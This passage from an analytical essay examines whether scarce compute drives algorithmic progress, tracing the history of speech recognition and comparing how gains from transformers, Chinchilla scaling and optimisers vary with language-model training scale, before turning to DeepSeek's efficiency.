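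In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy report that beam search remained the most widely used search technique for decades. They also say that Baker's company spent 15 years developing Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, always aiming for the best recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. In their account, the program stood out because its simpler algorithms gave more accuracy for the computation they used, not because it had a lower error rate than other methods.

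These examples support inducement better than most of the evidence from SAT solvers or chess, because the developers named the limit and then designed around it. But desktop computer owners were a very large potential market for the dictation program, so the market-size effect could explain part of the effort.

Compute was not the only constraint on speech recognition in the 1970s. Reddy blamed slow progress on the number of design choices, which he thought allowed between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The choices affected one another, so researchers could not judge most of them without a complete working program.

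### Neural networks in the 1990s

By the 1980s many researchers used hidden Markov models, usually with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the typical measurements for each sound as a sum of bell-shaped curves. Around 1990, Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and others showed that a neural network could take over this part of the job. They kept the hidden Markov model, which needs to know how probable the measurements would be if the speaker were making a given sound. A network estimates the reverse, the probability of each sound given the measurements. Bayes' rule connects the two:

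P(measurements | sound) = P(sound | measurements) · P(measurements) / P(sound)

P(measurements) is the same for every sound, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the program only has to divide the network's output by how common the sound is. Suppose the network gives "s" a probability of 0.6 and "z" a probability of 0.3, but "s" makes up 6% of speech and "z" only 1%. The scores are 10 and 30, so the measurements fit "z" better. The rest of the model then accounts for which sounds and words are likely to come next.

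These hybrids worked and took little compute to run. *A Recurrent Error Propagation Network Speech Recognition System* (Robinson and Fallside, 1990) describes a recurrent network, which feeds part of its output back into itself and so carries information from earlier sounds. *A Real-Time Recurrent Error Propagation Network Word Recognition System* (Robinson, 1992) describes a version that ran in real time on a workstation with an added signal-processing board. *Recent improvements to the Abbot large vocabulary CSR system* reports that a successor performed well with many fewer parameters than comparable standard systems.

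Other researchers improved the hybrids by changing the method. A network misses useful information if it treats a sound the same way regardless of the sounds around it. *Multiple State Context Dependent Phonetic Modeling with MLP* describes a network that took neighbouring sounds into account and made 20% fewer word errors than the same group's earlier hybrid.

Training the networks was much harder than running them. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (*Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, 2000) trained their recurrent networks on an array of 28 signal-processing chips, whose memory limited these networks to 256 feedback units and about 80,000 parameters. On other special-purpose hardware, they trained a larger network without feedback, with 8,000 hidden units and about 2.5 million parameters, using 142 hours of speech. That run took 21 days and made about 10^15 parameter updates.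 At roughly six operations per update, it used about 6 × 10^15 operations, or about an eightieth of what AlexNet used in 2012.

Before attempting the large run, Robinson and colleagues tested whether it would be worthwhile. They and others had worried that their networks could not make good use of more speech. They trained networks of four sizes, from 500 to 4,000 hidden units, on four amounts of speech, from about 9 to 74 hours. Errors fell substantially over the whole range when the network and the amount of speech grew together. The benefit of scale was therefore visible even on small budgets, unlike the value of the Vision Transformer, which later did not show when the model was trained on small collections of images.

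The difficulty was getting enough compute for the next step. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of speech takes about four times as much compute. After the 21-day run, another doubling would have taken 12 weeks on the same hardware, and the one after that nearly a year. Even the 16 test runs would have taken about 19 days in total, assuming the same hardware and the same number of passes through the data for each network.

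### Why the standard method stayed ahead

In a 1998 evaluation on broadcast news, the hybrid made about 30% more errors than the best systems. Robinson and colleagues thought much of the gap came from its failure to adapt to each speaker and to recording conditions. Researchers could adapt Gaussian mixtures with a well-established technique that did not work for neural networks. The hybrid's developers had also chosen to work on other problems. Better adaptation might have closed much of the gap without a larger training run.

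More compute was another possible way to lower the error rate. The 8,000-unit network, trained on about twice as much speech as a 4,000-unit one, made about 7% fewer errors on a small test set (25.4% against 27.2%). If each further doubling of network size and speech had removed another 7% of the errors, four more would have matched the best systems of 1998. They would have taken 256 times as much compute and about 2,300 hours of speech. Huang, Baker and Reddy write that under Moore's law, the compute available at a given cost doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that pace, a 256-fold increase takes 8 to 12 years, so the larger run would have become affordable between 2006 and 2010.

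This estimate fits the actual timing suspiciously well. It extrapolates from a single comparison, in which better training labels also helped. The competing systems also kept improving after 1998, and the estimate assumes someone would have transcribed 16 times as much speech. Still, it shows that a method can look clearly worse for a decade even when researchers already know how to improve it.

### What changed around 2010

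Huang, Baker and Reddy credit researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft with pioneering the new approach. Like the hybrids of 1990, their systems replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a network and kept the hidden Markov model. The networks were deeper, with more layers between input and output. They also typically distinguished among variants of each sound, which were grouped so that rare variants could share data, a grouping taken directly from the older Gaussian systems. The new systems made significantly fewer errors than the early hybrids.

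New methods therefore contributed, but several of them combined existing ideas in a new way. Developers also trained some early deep networks one layer at a time before training all the layers together. Researchers later found that they could often skip the layer-by-layer training when they had enough transcribed speech, which suggests that it was not the essential advance.

Compute had changed in kind as well as quantity. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains that ordinary processors handle varied instructions well but have to move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which soon fills that channel. Graphics processors (GPUs) can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could pick out cats. A year later, another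 team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Faster training also let researchers run more experiments. On a machine 256 times faster, the 21-day run would take about two hours, so a team could compare dozens of designs in the time one had taken before. Researchers in the 1990s had a reason to look for better networks because compute was scarce, but the same scarcity made it slow to test them.

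More compute did not make every old idea succeed at once. GPUs were already in use when Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) called the results of recurrent networks in speech recognition "disappointing" compared with those of deep networks without feedback. The researchers tried stacking several recurrent layers and changing how the network learned. Recurrent networks had been in use for more than two decades by then, so slow machines cannot be the only reason for their slow progress.

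Some older methods became less valuable. Gaussian systems worked better when researchers first processed the sound in ways that discarded part of the information. According to Huang, Baker and Reddy, researchers using deep networks went back to simpler measurements and let the network learn which details mattered. Convolution lost some of its value in vision in much the same way.

In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, Awni Hannun attributes the progress between 2010 and 2020 to exponential growth in compute and data. Systems such as Baidu's Deep Speech 2 and OpenAI's Whisper were trained on much more speech than systems of the 1990s, and used one network to do most of what had been done in separate stages. The effects of compute and data are hard to separate because a larger network needs more speech to be worth training, and training on more speech takes more compute.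 Hannun's explanation also leaves open how much progress the same growth would have brought with the methods of 1998.

### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

The best systems now make very few mistakes on clear recordings of common languages. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that made 11.9% fewer errors than its strongest competitor on recordings of people reading books. The difference was 0.16 percentage points, which implies that the model's error rate was about 1.2%. The model's developers ran the tests, and it had the lowest error rate on only four of the seven test sets.

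Harpy's 3% looks close to that, but Harpy only had to choose among 1,011 words in a fixed grammar. As recognition improved, researchers moved on to harder tests. Measuring algorithmic gain only by how much compute a modern system needs to match Harpy would therefore miss most of the progress, just as the AlexNet target misses much of the progress in vision.

Recent models also need little compute to run. In the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model from IBM gets 5.52% of words wrong on average over several English collections and transcribes 280 seconds of speech per second. An older IBM model with eight billion parameters gets 5.76% wrong and runs about half as fast. The improvement could be due to better training data just as easily as better algorithms. But it shows that developers still find ways to use less compute when it is abundant, perhaps because they now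 have so many recordings to transcribe.

Performance varies much more outside standard tests. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that ten of 13 system configurations got between 3.9% and 9.5% of words wrong in quiet English speech. Two systems that got 7.4% and 7.3% wrong there got 34.7% and 8.8% wrong when people whispered. Several systems had error rates above 85% in Urdu. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests 40 systems on accented, emotional, noisy and conversational speech because older benchmarks rarely include it. Progress on clear English may therefore be a poor measure of progress on other kinds of speech and in other languages.

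### The Bitter Lesson and the Hardware Lottery

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the methods that make the most of growing compute win in the long run. He says researchers usually act as if their compute will stay constant, which makes building in what people know about the problem the obvious way to improve a program. This helps at first, but later it stops helping and may even get in the way, because the program becomes too complicated to benefit from faster machines. General methods based on search and learning eventually overtake such programs.

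Speech recognition is one of Rich Sutton's main examples in "The Bitter Lesson", along with chess, Go and vision. If he is right, scarcity leads researchers to save compute, but often through methods that will soon be obsolete. The same shortage would then both induce innovation and slow long-run progress.

Sutton's account of the 1970s is less convincing than his general argument. He writes that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models did much more computation than their rivals and won DARPA's competition. Dragon fits that description, but Harpy met DARPA's goals. Harpy searched far fewer paths than Dragon's method would have, left out Dragon's transition probabilities, and relied on detailed rules about grammar and pronunciation. Hearsay-II, which had separate modules for different kinds of knowledge, used more compute than Harpy and was less accurate. Reddy wrote soon afterwards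 that later systems did not use the Markov model.

The following decades fit better. Hidden Markov models became standard, and deep networns then replaced much of what researchers had built in by hand. Huang, Baker and Reddy grouped Harpy with Dragon because both treated recognition as one search through one network. Harpy was therefore an early success for a simple, general method, but it succeeded by using less compute.

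Using more compute well also takes algorithmic work. The search-based chess programs that Sutton favours owe much of their recent progress to better algorithms, as tests of Stockfish showed. His argument is about which algorithms benefit from growing compute, so it does not imply that algorithms account for only a small share of progress.

Hooker instead attributes the long wait to a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost for decades is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to running them. Specialised machines were expensive, and general-purpose processors improved so quickly that the specialised machines soon lost any advantage. Even now, she reports, a new chip takes two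 or three years and $30–80 million to develop.

On this view, compute can be plentiful overall and still scarce for a particular method. An operation on a processor that suits the method is more useful than one on a processor that spends most of its time waiting for data, so the price of an average operation is a poor measure of scarcity. GPUs ended the shortage for neural networks largely by accident, because the video game market was big enough to pay for their development.

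*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can also influence hardware, for example by writing algorithms for machines that are not yet common, which creates demand for them. Speech researchers of the 1990s went further and had machines built for neural networks. Hooker lists one of these, the Ring Array Processor, among machines designed for logic programming, but Robinson and colleagues used it to train their recurrent networks. Speech researchers therefore had suitable hardware, but not enough of it, and the machines had too few customers to pay for many new generations.

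The hardware explanation is also hard to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can see how an idea would have done on different machines. The 1998 evaluation suggests that better hardware would have helped the hybrids, but so would a good way to adapt them to each speaker.

Huang, Baker and Reddy give more weight to statistical learning, which they call the most significant driving force, together with the computing and data that supported it. Learning from examples let one model handle sounds, words and grammar together. They also credit the organisations that collected speech data and made it available to everyone. Sphinx, a 1987 program from Carnegie Mellon, could recognise speech from new speakers mainly because it had been trained on recordings of many people. A faster computer could not have done this with recordings of only one person. All three took part in the history they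 describe, but Robinson's experiments support their view that data and compute helped more together than separately.

Shared evaluations helped researchers tell which methods worked, but they may also have discouraged work on methods that needed faster computers, because they rewarded whatever worked best on the machines available at the time. A laboratory that wanted to do well in 1998 had good reason to refine Gaussian mixtures, even if it suspected that neural networks would be better on the machines of 2010.

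### What scarcity produced and what it delayed

Scarce compute seems to have both produced useful methods and delayed better ones. The compute-saving methods that lasted let programs do the same task with fewer operations. Beam search was at least as useful with 65,000 words as with 1,011, since a full search of the larger vocabulary was impractical. Robinson and colleagues added a rule to ignore improbable sounds, which typically cut the search by over 60% with almost no extra errors. Methods that saved compute by building in assumptions about speech were less durable, because networks could eventually learn more accurate versions from data.

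The delay is clearest in neural networks. In the two decades after 1990, researchers had a strong reason to look for a way to train these networks with far less compute, since a single run could occupy their best hardware for three weeks. They didn't find one, which suggests that a shortage of compute was not enough to produce a substitute for it. Robinson and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and developers still train deep networks with variants of it. Faster machines did more than new algorithms to ease the shortage. A lack of data and methods also contributed to the delay.

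## Do the algorithmic gains in language models depend on training scale?

Speech researchers in the 1990s lacked the compute to train much larger versions of their networks. Developers of language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, increased their training compute about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. If algorithmic gains depend on the amount of compute, we should see that dependence in language models.

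The switch from recurrent networks to transformers seems to have saved more compute the larger the training run. Most smaller improvements saved about the same at every size tested, and some saved less as models grew. The evidence comes mainly from small experiments, so the size of the largest gains at modern training scales is very uncertain.

### An estimate that assumes equal gains at every scale

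For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 language models with results on three standard collections of text, including 25 that they tested themselves. For 231 of these they had all the information they needed: the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the loss on the test text. They then fitted an equation of the form

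L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A, B, α and β are constants. The effective values of N and D are the real values multiplied by a factor that grows by the same percentage every year. In this equation, better algorithms have the same effect as a larger network or more training text, and the factor is the same for a student's experiment as for the largest training run.

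The central estimates were 0.068 for α and 0.040 for β. Better algorithms reduced the first term by about 0.4% a year and the second by about 3.6%, so effective parameters double every 12 years and effective data every nine months. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles about every 8.7 months. Neither yearly rate is statistically significant by itself, so the apparent finding that nearly all the progress came from better use of data is uncertain. Only the combined rate is reasonably well determined. Its median doubling time over many resamples of the data was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

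That interval becomes very wide over a long period. From 2014 to 2023, a doubling time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while the ends of the interval give 190-fold and 17-million-fold. The better-known 22,000-fold gain comes from a slightly faster rate, based on ten versions of the equation. Ho and colleagues compare it with million-fold growth in compute, which makes the algorithmic share 42%. Using the ten-million-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite lowers the share to 38%.

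Shapley values give algorithms smaller shares, and these shares fall as training compute grows. Algorithms account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, 33% from the same 2012 network to a 2018 transformer, 25% to GPT-2 and 19% to GPT-3. These values divide up the fall in prediction error, not the orders of magnitude of compute, so they are not directly comparable with the 42%. The decline resembles the one in image recognition. It supports only the arithmetic claim, because this equation also fixes the rate of algorithmic progress.

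Ho and colleagues could not really test with their data whether gains are equal at every scale. They also tried versions of the equation with different kinds of exponents, including exponents that change over time. These predicted the results of held-out models almost as well as the main version did, and the difference was too small to show that the exponents had stayed the same.

Their estimate for the transformer has the same limitation. They assumed that using one cuts the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. This implies similar gains at 10^22 operations (6.6-fold) and 10^25 (7.2-fold), but the similarity follows largely from the assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledged the problem, calling the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, noting that their data contained no gain of even 10,000-fold, and warning that recent innovations might bring little or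 no benefit in much smaller models.

### Searching for the missing gains

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
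| Normalising the numbers before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters, instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding, which tells the network how far apart two tokens are | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer kind of artificial neuron | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for how fast the network learns | under 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, they found a 1.3-fold difference, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.4-fold. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern network than in its original one because the other components no longer suit it. Gains in image recognition overlapped similarly.

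At this scale, the full modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the kind of recurrent network researchers used before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from the literature for improvements they could not easily test: a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token; 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens; and three for better training text. The four factors multiply to about 60, which leaves a further factor of more than 350 to explain.

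### Comparing two kinds of network at several sizes

The missing factor could come from gains that are larger in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained eight sizes of LSTM, from 1.6 to 11 million parameters, and eight sizes of transformer, from 1.6 to 29 million. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, so it reads one token at a time, whereas a transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in the passage.

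The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew quickly as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. An older transformer design, without the newer components, improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the small gains from those components changed little as compute grew.

These figures allow a rough check of the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues took the irreducible loss to be 1.9, which leaves reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5. Their transformer's reducible loss fell as C^(-0.094), where C is compute, so going from the higher loss to the lower one took

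(3.4 / 2.5)^(1/0.094) ≈ 26

times as much compute. Over that range, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 to 26, or 4.1-fold. In the formula for a scale-dependent gain, the advantage grows as C^(β/α - 1), where β is now the transformer's exponent and α is the LSTM's. The power that turns 26 into 4.1 is 0.43, so β/α is about 1.43 and the LSTM's exponent is about 0.066. The difference between 0.094 and 0.066 looks small, but it compounds over many orders of magnitude.

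The paper's revised version has slightly different fitted curves. For the older transformer design, they imply the following gains over the LSTM, with the budget measured by the transformer's compute:

| Transformer's compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400 |

The second budget is 1.3 million times the first, and the gain is 100 times larger. The gain therefore grows as C^0.33, which implies that β/α is about 1.33. Each tenfold rise in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage, even if nobody improves the transformer.

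In the first version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023. This was the product of 725 for the transformer, 3.7 for a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data, and 2.6 for all the gains that do not depend on scale. In the revision, they lowered the transformer's factor to 352 and the total to about 3,360. On a log scale, scale-dependent gains make up nearly 90% of the total in both versions.

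### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The factor of 3.7 comes from a change in advice about how to divide training compute between network size and text. Because compute is roughly 6·N·D, a developer with 100 times more compute can train a network 100 times larger, use 100 times more text, or choose something in between. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the increase into a larger network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and text should grow equally, in this case tenfold each. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

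The newer rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on about 1.7. A developer who follows the older rule ends up with a model too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

The gain from the newer rule also depends on scale, though less regularly than the transformer's. The two rules give similar results within the range Kaplan's team tested. Beyond that range, the older rule puts too much compute into parameters, and the excess grows with scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for PaLM, a much larger Google model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a factor of 3.7 at about 10^22 operations and nearly 10 at 2 × 10^23.

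Later researchers traced part of the original mistake to the small size of the experiments. Kaplan's team had also left some parameters out of its count and had not adjusted the warmup period at the start of training to the size of the run. Small experiments can therefore produce a rule that works well at their scale but wastes most of the compute in a very large run. The correction most helped those who could afford such runs.

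### Gains that shrink as models grow

Optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters during training, show the opposite pattern. AdamW has long been the standard, and inventors of alternatives often claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with careful tuning of each optimiser's settings.

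The best rival optimizers were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Because data grew in proportion to parameters, the larger models took about 85 times as much compute. If the decline continued at the same rate, the advantage over AdamW would disappear at roughly three billion parameters. Extrapolating from two points is unreliable, though. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, also chose a version of Muon, one of the rivals.

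Many of the larger speedups claimed for new optimisers came partly from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so comparisons with the original recipe overstated the benefit of switching optimisers.

The best optimiser also depends on a team's hardware. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, while another group found the reverse at about the same time. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the number of tokens the network processes between adjustments. They had 128 of Google's TPU chips, which work efficiently only with large batches, while the other group apparently used between one and eight graphics processors, for which smaller batches can be better. Small batches give noisier information about how to adjust the network, and Mars is designed to reduce that noise. The best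 optimiser for a team with little compute may therefore differ from the best one for a team with more.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues directly tested methods they had classed as compute-dependent or compute-independent. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for the same number of steps. The table shows their results alongside the others. A gain below 1 means the newer method did worse.

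| Method | Gain in the smaller case | Gain in the larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 14 | 1,400, by extrapolation |
| Sparse attention, which looks at only some earlier tokens (Sanderson and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory (Sanderson and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (Sanderson and colleagues) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
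| Rotary encoding (Sanderson and colleagues) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Best alternative to AdamW (Wen and colleagues) | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Both compute-dependent methods did much better in the larger network, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the two supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half of their advantage. Combined with FlashAttention, a faster way of running the same calculation, they gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller network and a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one. The larger network was only twice the size, so "compute-independent" overstates how well these gains hold at different scales.

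The experiment is too small to settle much. Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000. In the larger network, sparse and multi-query attention also both reached a lower loss than the unmodified network, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, but the table lists 0.96 and 0.93. If the losses are right, the gains rose more with scale than the table shows.

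Other results for rotary encoding do not fit a steady decline. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 1.44 in a network far smaller than either of Sanderson's, and an earlier study found gains between 1.1 and 1.3. Differences in passage length might explain this, since the method is mainly meant to handle long texts.

Estimates for mixture-of-experts models differ even more. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of at least sevenfold, based mainly on a Google model that trained about seven times faster than an ordinary one. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several comparisons and estimated a gain of at most twofold. Both groups think the method may work better at large scale, and developers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts, so the gain may still be growing.

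### Can small experiments predict large training runs?

The claim that the transformer's gain reaches the hundreds or thousands depends on a long extrapolation. By the 6·N·D rule, the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained used about 2 × 10^17 operations. Their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 is about 65,000 times larger. Over that distance, changing β/α from 1.43 to 1.33 cuts the predicted gain by a factor of three. When they varied their assumptions, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes even the original 22,000.

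The transformer's gain also depends on their choice of 2023 budget, which follows a trend line through notable models. But Ho and colleagues put the largest models of the time at about 10^25 operations, and extending the revised curves that far would raise the gain from 1,400 to about 12,000.

Translation results from the paper that introduced the transformer allow a check at larger compute budgets. According to Sanderson and colleagues, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 operations did at least as well as an older network trained with 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold gain. A larger transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 operations, matched a combination of several older networks that had used 1.2 × 10^21, a 52-fold gain. Between these two points the gain grew as C^0.42, close to the rate in Gundlach's experiments. But the gains are only a quarter to a third of what the revised curves predict at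 those budgets, perhaps because the transformers were compared with the best translation systems of 2017 and not plain LSTMs. The two comparisons also used different older systems, and combining several networks, as in the second, is an inefficient use of compute.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether changing a model's design can alter the exponent. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers for speech improved faster with scale than LSTMs. Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared several translation networks, including one that mixed LSTM and transformer parts, and found little difference in how they improved with more data. Many theorists expect the exponent to depend mainly on the data.

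The choice of baseline is another weak point. Wen and colleagues showed that a neglected baseline can easily exaggerate a gain, and researchers have spent far more effort on scaling transformers than LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM at every size and left out improved versions from after 2018. They tuned the learning rate equally for both designs, and their transformer's exponent is close to another group's, but they accept that a thorough search for better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or change how it grows. They could also have understated the transformer's advantage by using short passages. Their networks read 128 tokens at a time, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts.

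Nobody would have trained an LSTM with 10^22 operations, so even a perfectly tuned one would be an artificial baseline at that scale, much like the uniform grid in the ITER plan. Without transformers, developers might have improved LSTMs, turned to other designs or spent less on compute.

A better test would not need much compute. According to the revised curves, an LSTM would need about 6 × 10^19 operations to match a transformer trained with 10^18. Wen's university team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to eight times the recommended amount of text. The longest of those runs took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations each, more than 20 times what the LSTM would need. If the LSTM matched the transformer with only 10^19 operations, the claim of a gain in the thousands would be hard to defend.

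Until someone runs such a test, it is too early to conclude that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence for this conclusive. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that the transformer's advantage grew over the range they tested, but not that it kept growing at the same rate for another five orders of magnitude.

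### Better data and gains after pretraining

The revised total from Gundlach and colleagues is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. Better training text and better ways of splitting it into tokens could account for much of the difference. The literature gives factors of 3 for the text and 1.6 for the splitting, which would bring the total to about 16,000. The estimate for data is uncertain. The developers of one carefully filtered collection claimed a tenfold saving, while most common collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data.

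The 22,000 figure may be too high. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill (2025) found that progress could be ten times smaller after correcting for the link between a model's compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. In that case, no progress would be left unexplained. Because both totals are so uncertain, their rough agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

These figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason step by step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, so part of this gain comes from moving compute from training to use. Some important methods, such as splitting one training run across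 thousands of chips, make large runs possible without reducing the number of operations.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers more of this recent progress because its measure of capability combines scores from many tests. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Improvements made after pretraining may partly explain the higher estimates, since they raise test scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting ordinary text.

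### What compute growth adds to the measured gain

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new algorithms. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If the advantage grows as C^0.33, this increase in compute alone raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 60% a year. On a log scale, that is about half of the yearly progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, so part of that progress may have come from training transformers with more compute rather than from a series of new inventions.

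The apparent rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because each model has the same twofold advantage over it. The comparison with the ordinary transformer is more useful for judging whether researchers are still finding better algorithms.

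Growth of this kind also affects the algorithmic share. Suppose compute rises by some factor G and nobody invents anything. The transformer's gain over the LSTM rises by G^0.33, and the share of progress that the formula assigns to algorithms is

0.33 / (0.33 + 1) ≈ 25%

The algorithmic share of progress is the same whether compute grows 100-fold or a million-fold, but the algorithmic gain rises about 4.5-fold in the first case and 90-fold in the second. The same idea therefore produces a much larger algorithmic gain in a field whose compute grows quickly.

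Most of these gains were larger at larger training scales, which is the reverse of the simple claim that scarce compute brings more algorithmic progress. A developer with a small budget would have saved relatively little compute by adopting the transformer, gained little from Chinchilla scaling, and used more compute with sparse attention. Better optimisers are the main exception. They helped most in the smallest models, and they fit the economists' description of a technology that saves compute. But their gain, which falls from a factor of 1.4 to 1.1 as models grow, is much smaller than even a cautious estimate of the gain from the transformer.

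However, the transformer's gain was already clear at the small compute budgets of 2017, when it reduced the compute needed for translation by a factor of 20 to 50. Its inventors therefore did not have to guess that it would do well at larger scale. Sparse attention would have been easier to miss, because its gain was below 1 at small scale.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explores an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise a model's capabilities only as far as its training compute allows. Even a sudden leap in algorithm quality would then bring little benefit until developers had built enough machines to use it. This case is too extreme to describe the past, because the modern components of the transformer saved some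 compute at every size that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Sanderson and colleagues are more hopeful and conclude that models could keep improving through such methods even if compute stopped growing. The gains they measured, 3.5-fold in one small network and 1.8-fold in a slightly larger one, suggest that the improvement would be much slower.

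## Do AI developers with less compute find better algorithms?

Some language model developers have far less compute than their competitors, so their record is another test of the scarcity hypothesis. The best known is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that American export controls have kept from buying the most advanced chips. Its models are unusually efficient, but their efficiency has mostly kept pace with an existing trend, and many of their methods came from elsewhere. The shortage seems to have influenced what DeepSeek's researchers worked on, but there is little sign that it made their algorithms improve faster than other developers'.

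### Compute for training and compute for research

A developer usually does its research and its final training runs on the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also counts the compute used to run AI systems that help with research.

When those chips are scarce, the developer has more reason to save compute but can run fewer experiments to find out how.

Suppose a developer splits its compute between research, R, and the final training run, F, and the efficiency of its algorithms grows as R^(1/3). Its effective compute is then R^(1/3) · F, which is largest when it spends a quarter of its compute on research, whatever the total. A competitor with a tenth of the compute would make the same split, and its algorithms would be 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times less efficient. To do better, it would have to copy methods, hire better researchers or choose its experiments more carefully.

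The exponent of 1/3 is only an illustration, but it implies a realistic split between research and training compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) cite a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia made this version of its H100 for China, with slower links between chips to comply with American rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those chip-hours and was finished in less than two months on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, all of the training cost $5.576 million.

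For comparison, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's model or worse. DeepSeek combined several methods that saved different resources.

Sparse expert layers saved the most training compute. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, 11 times as many as V3. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so this ratio matches the 11-fold difference in chip-hours. The match is partly luck, because the chips and number formats also differed.

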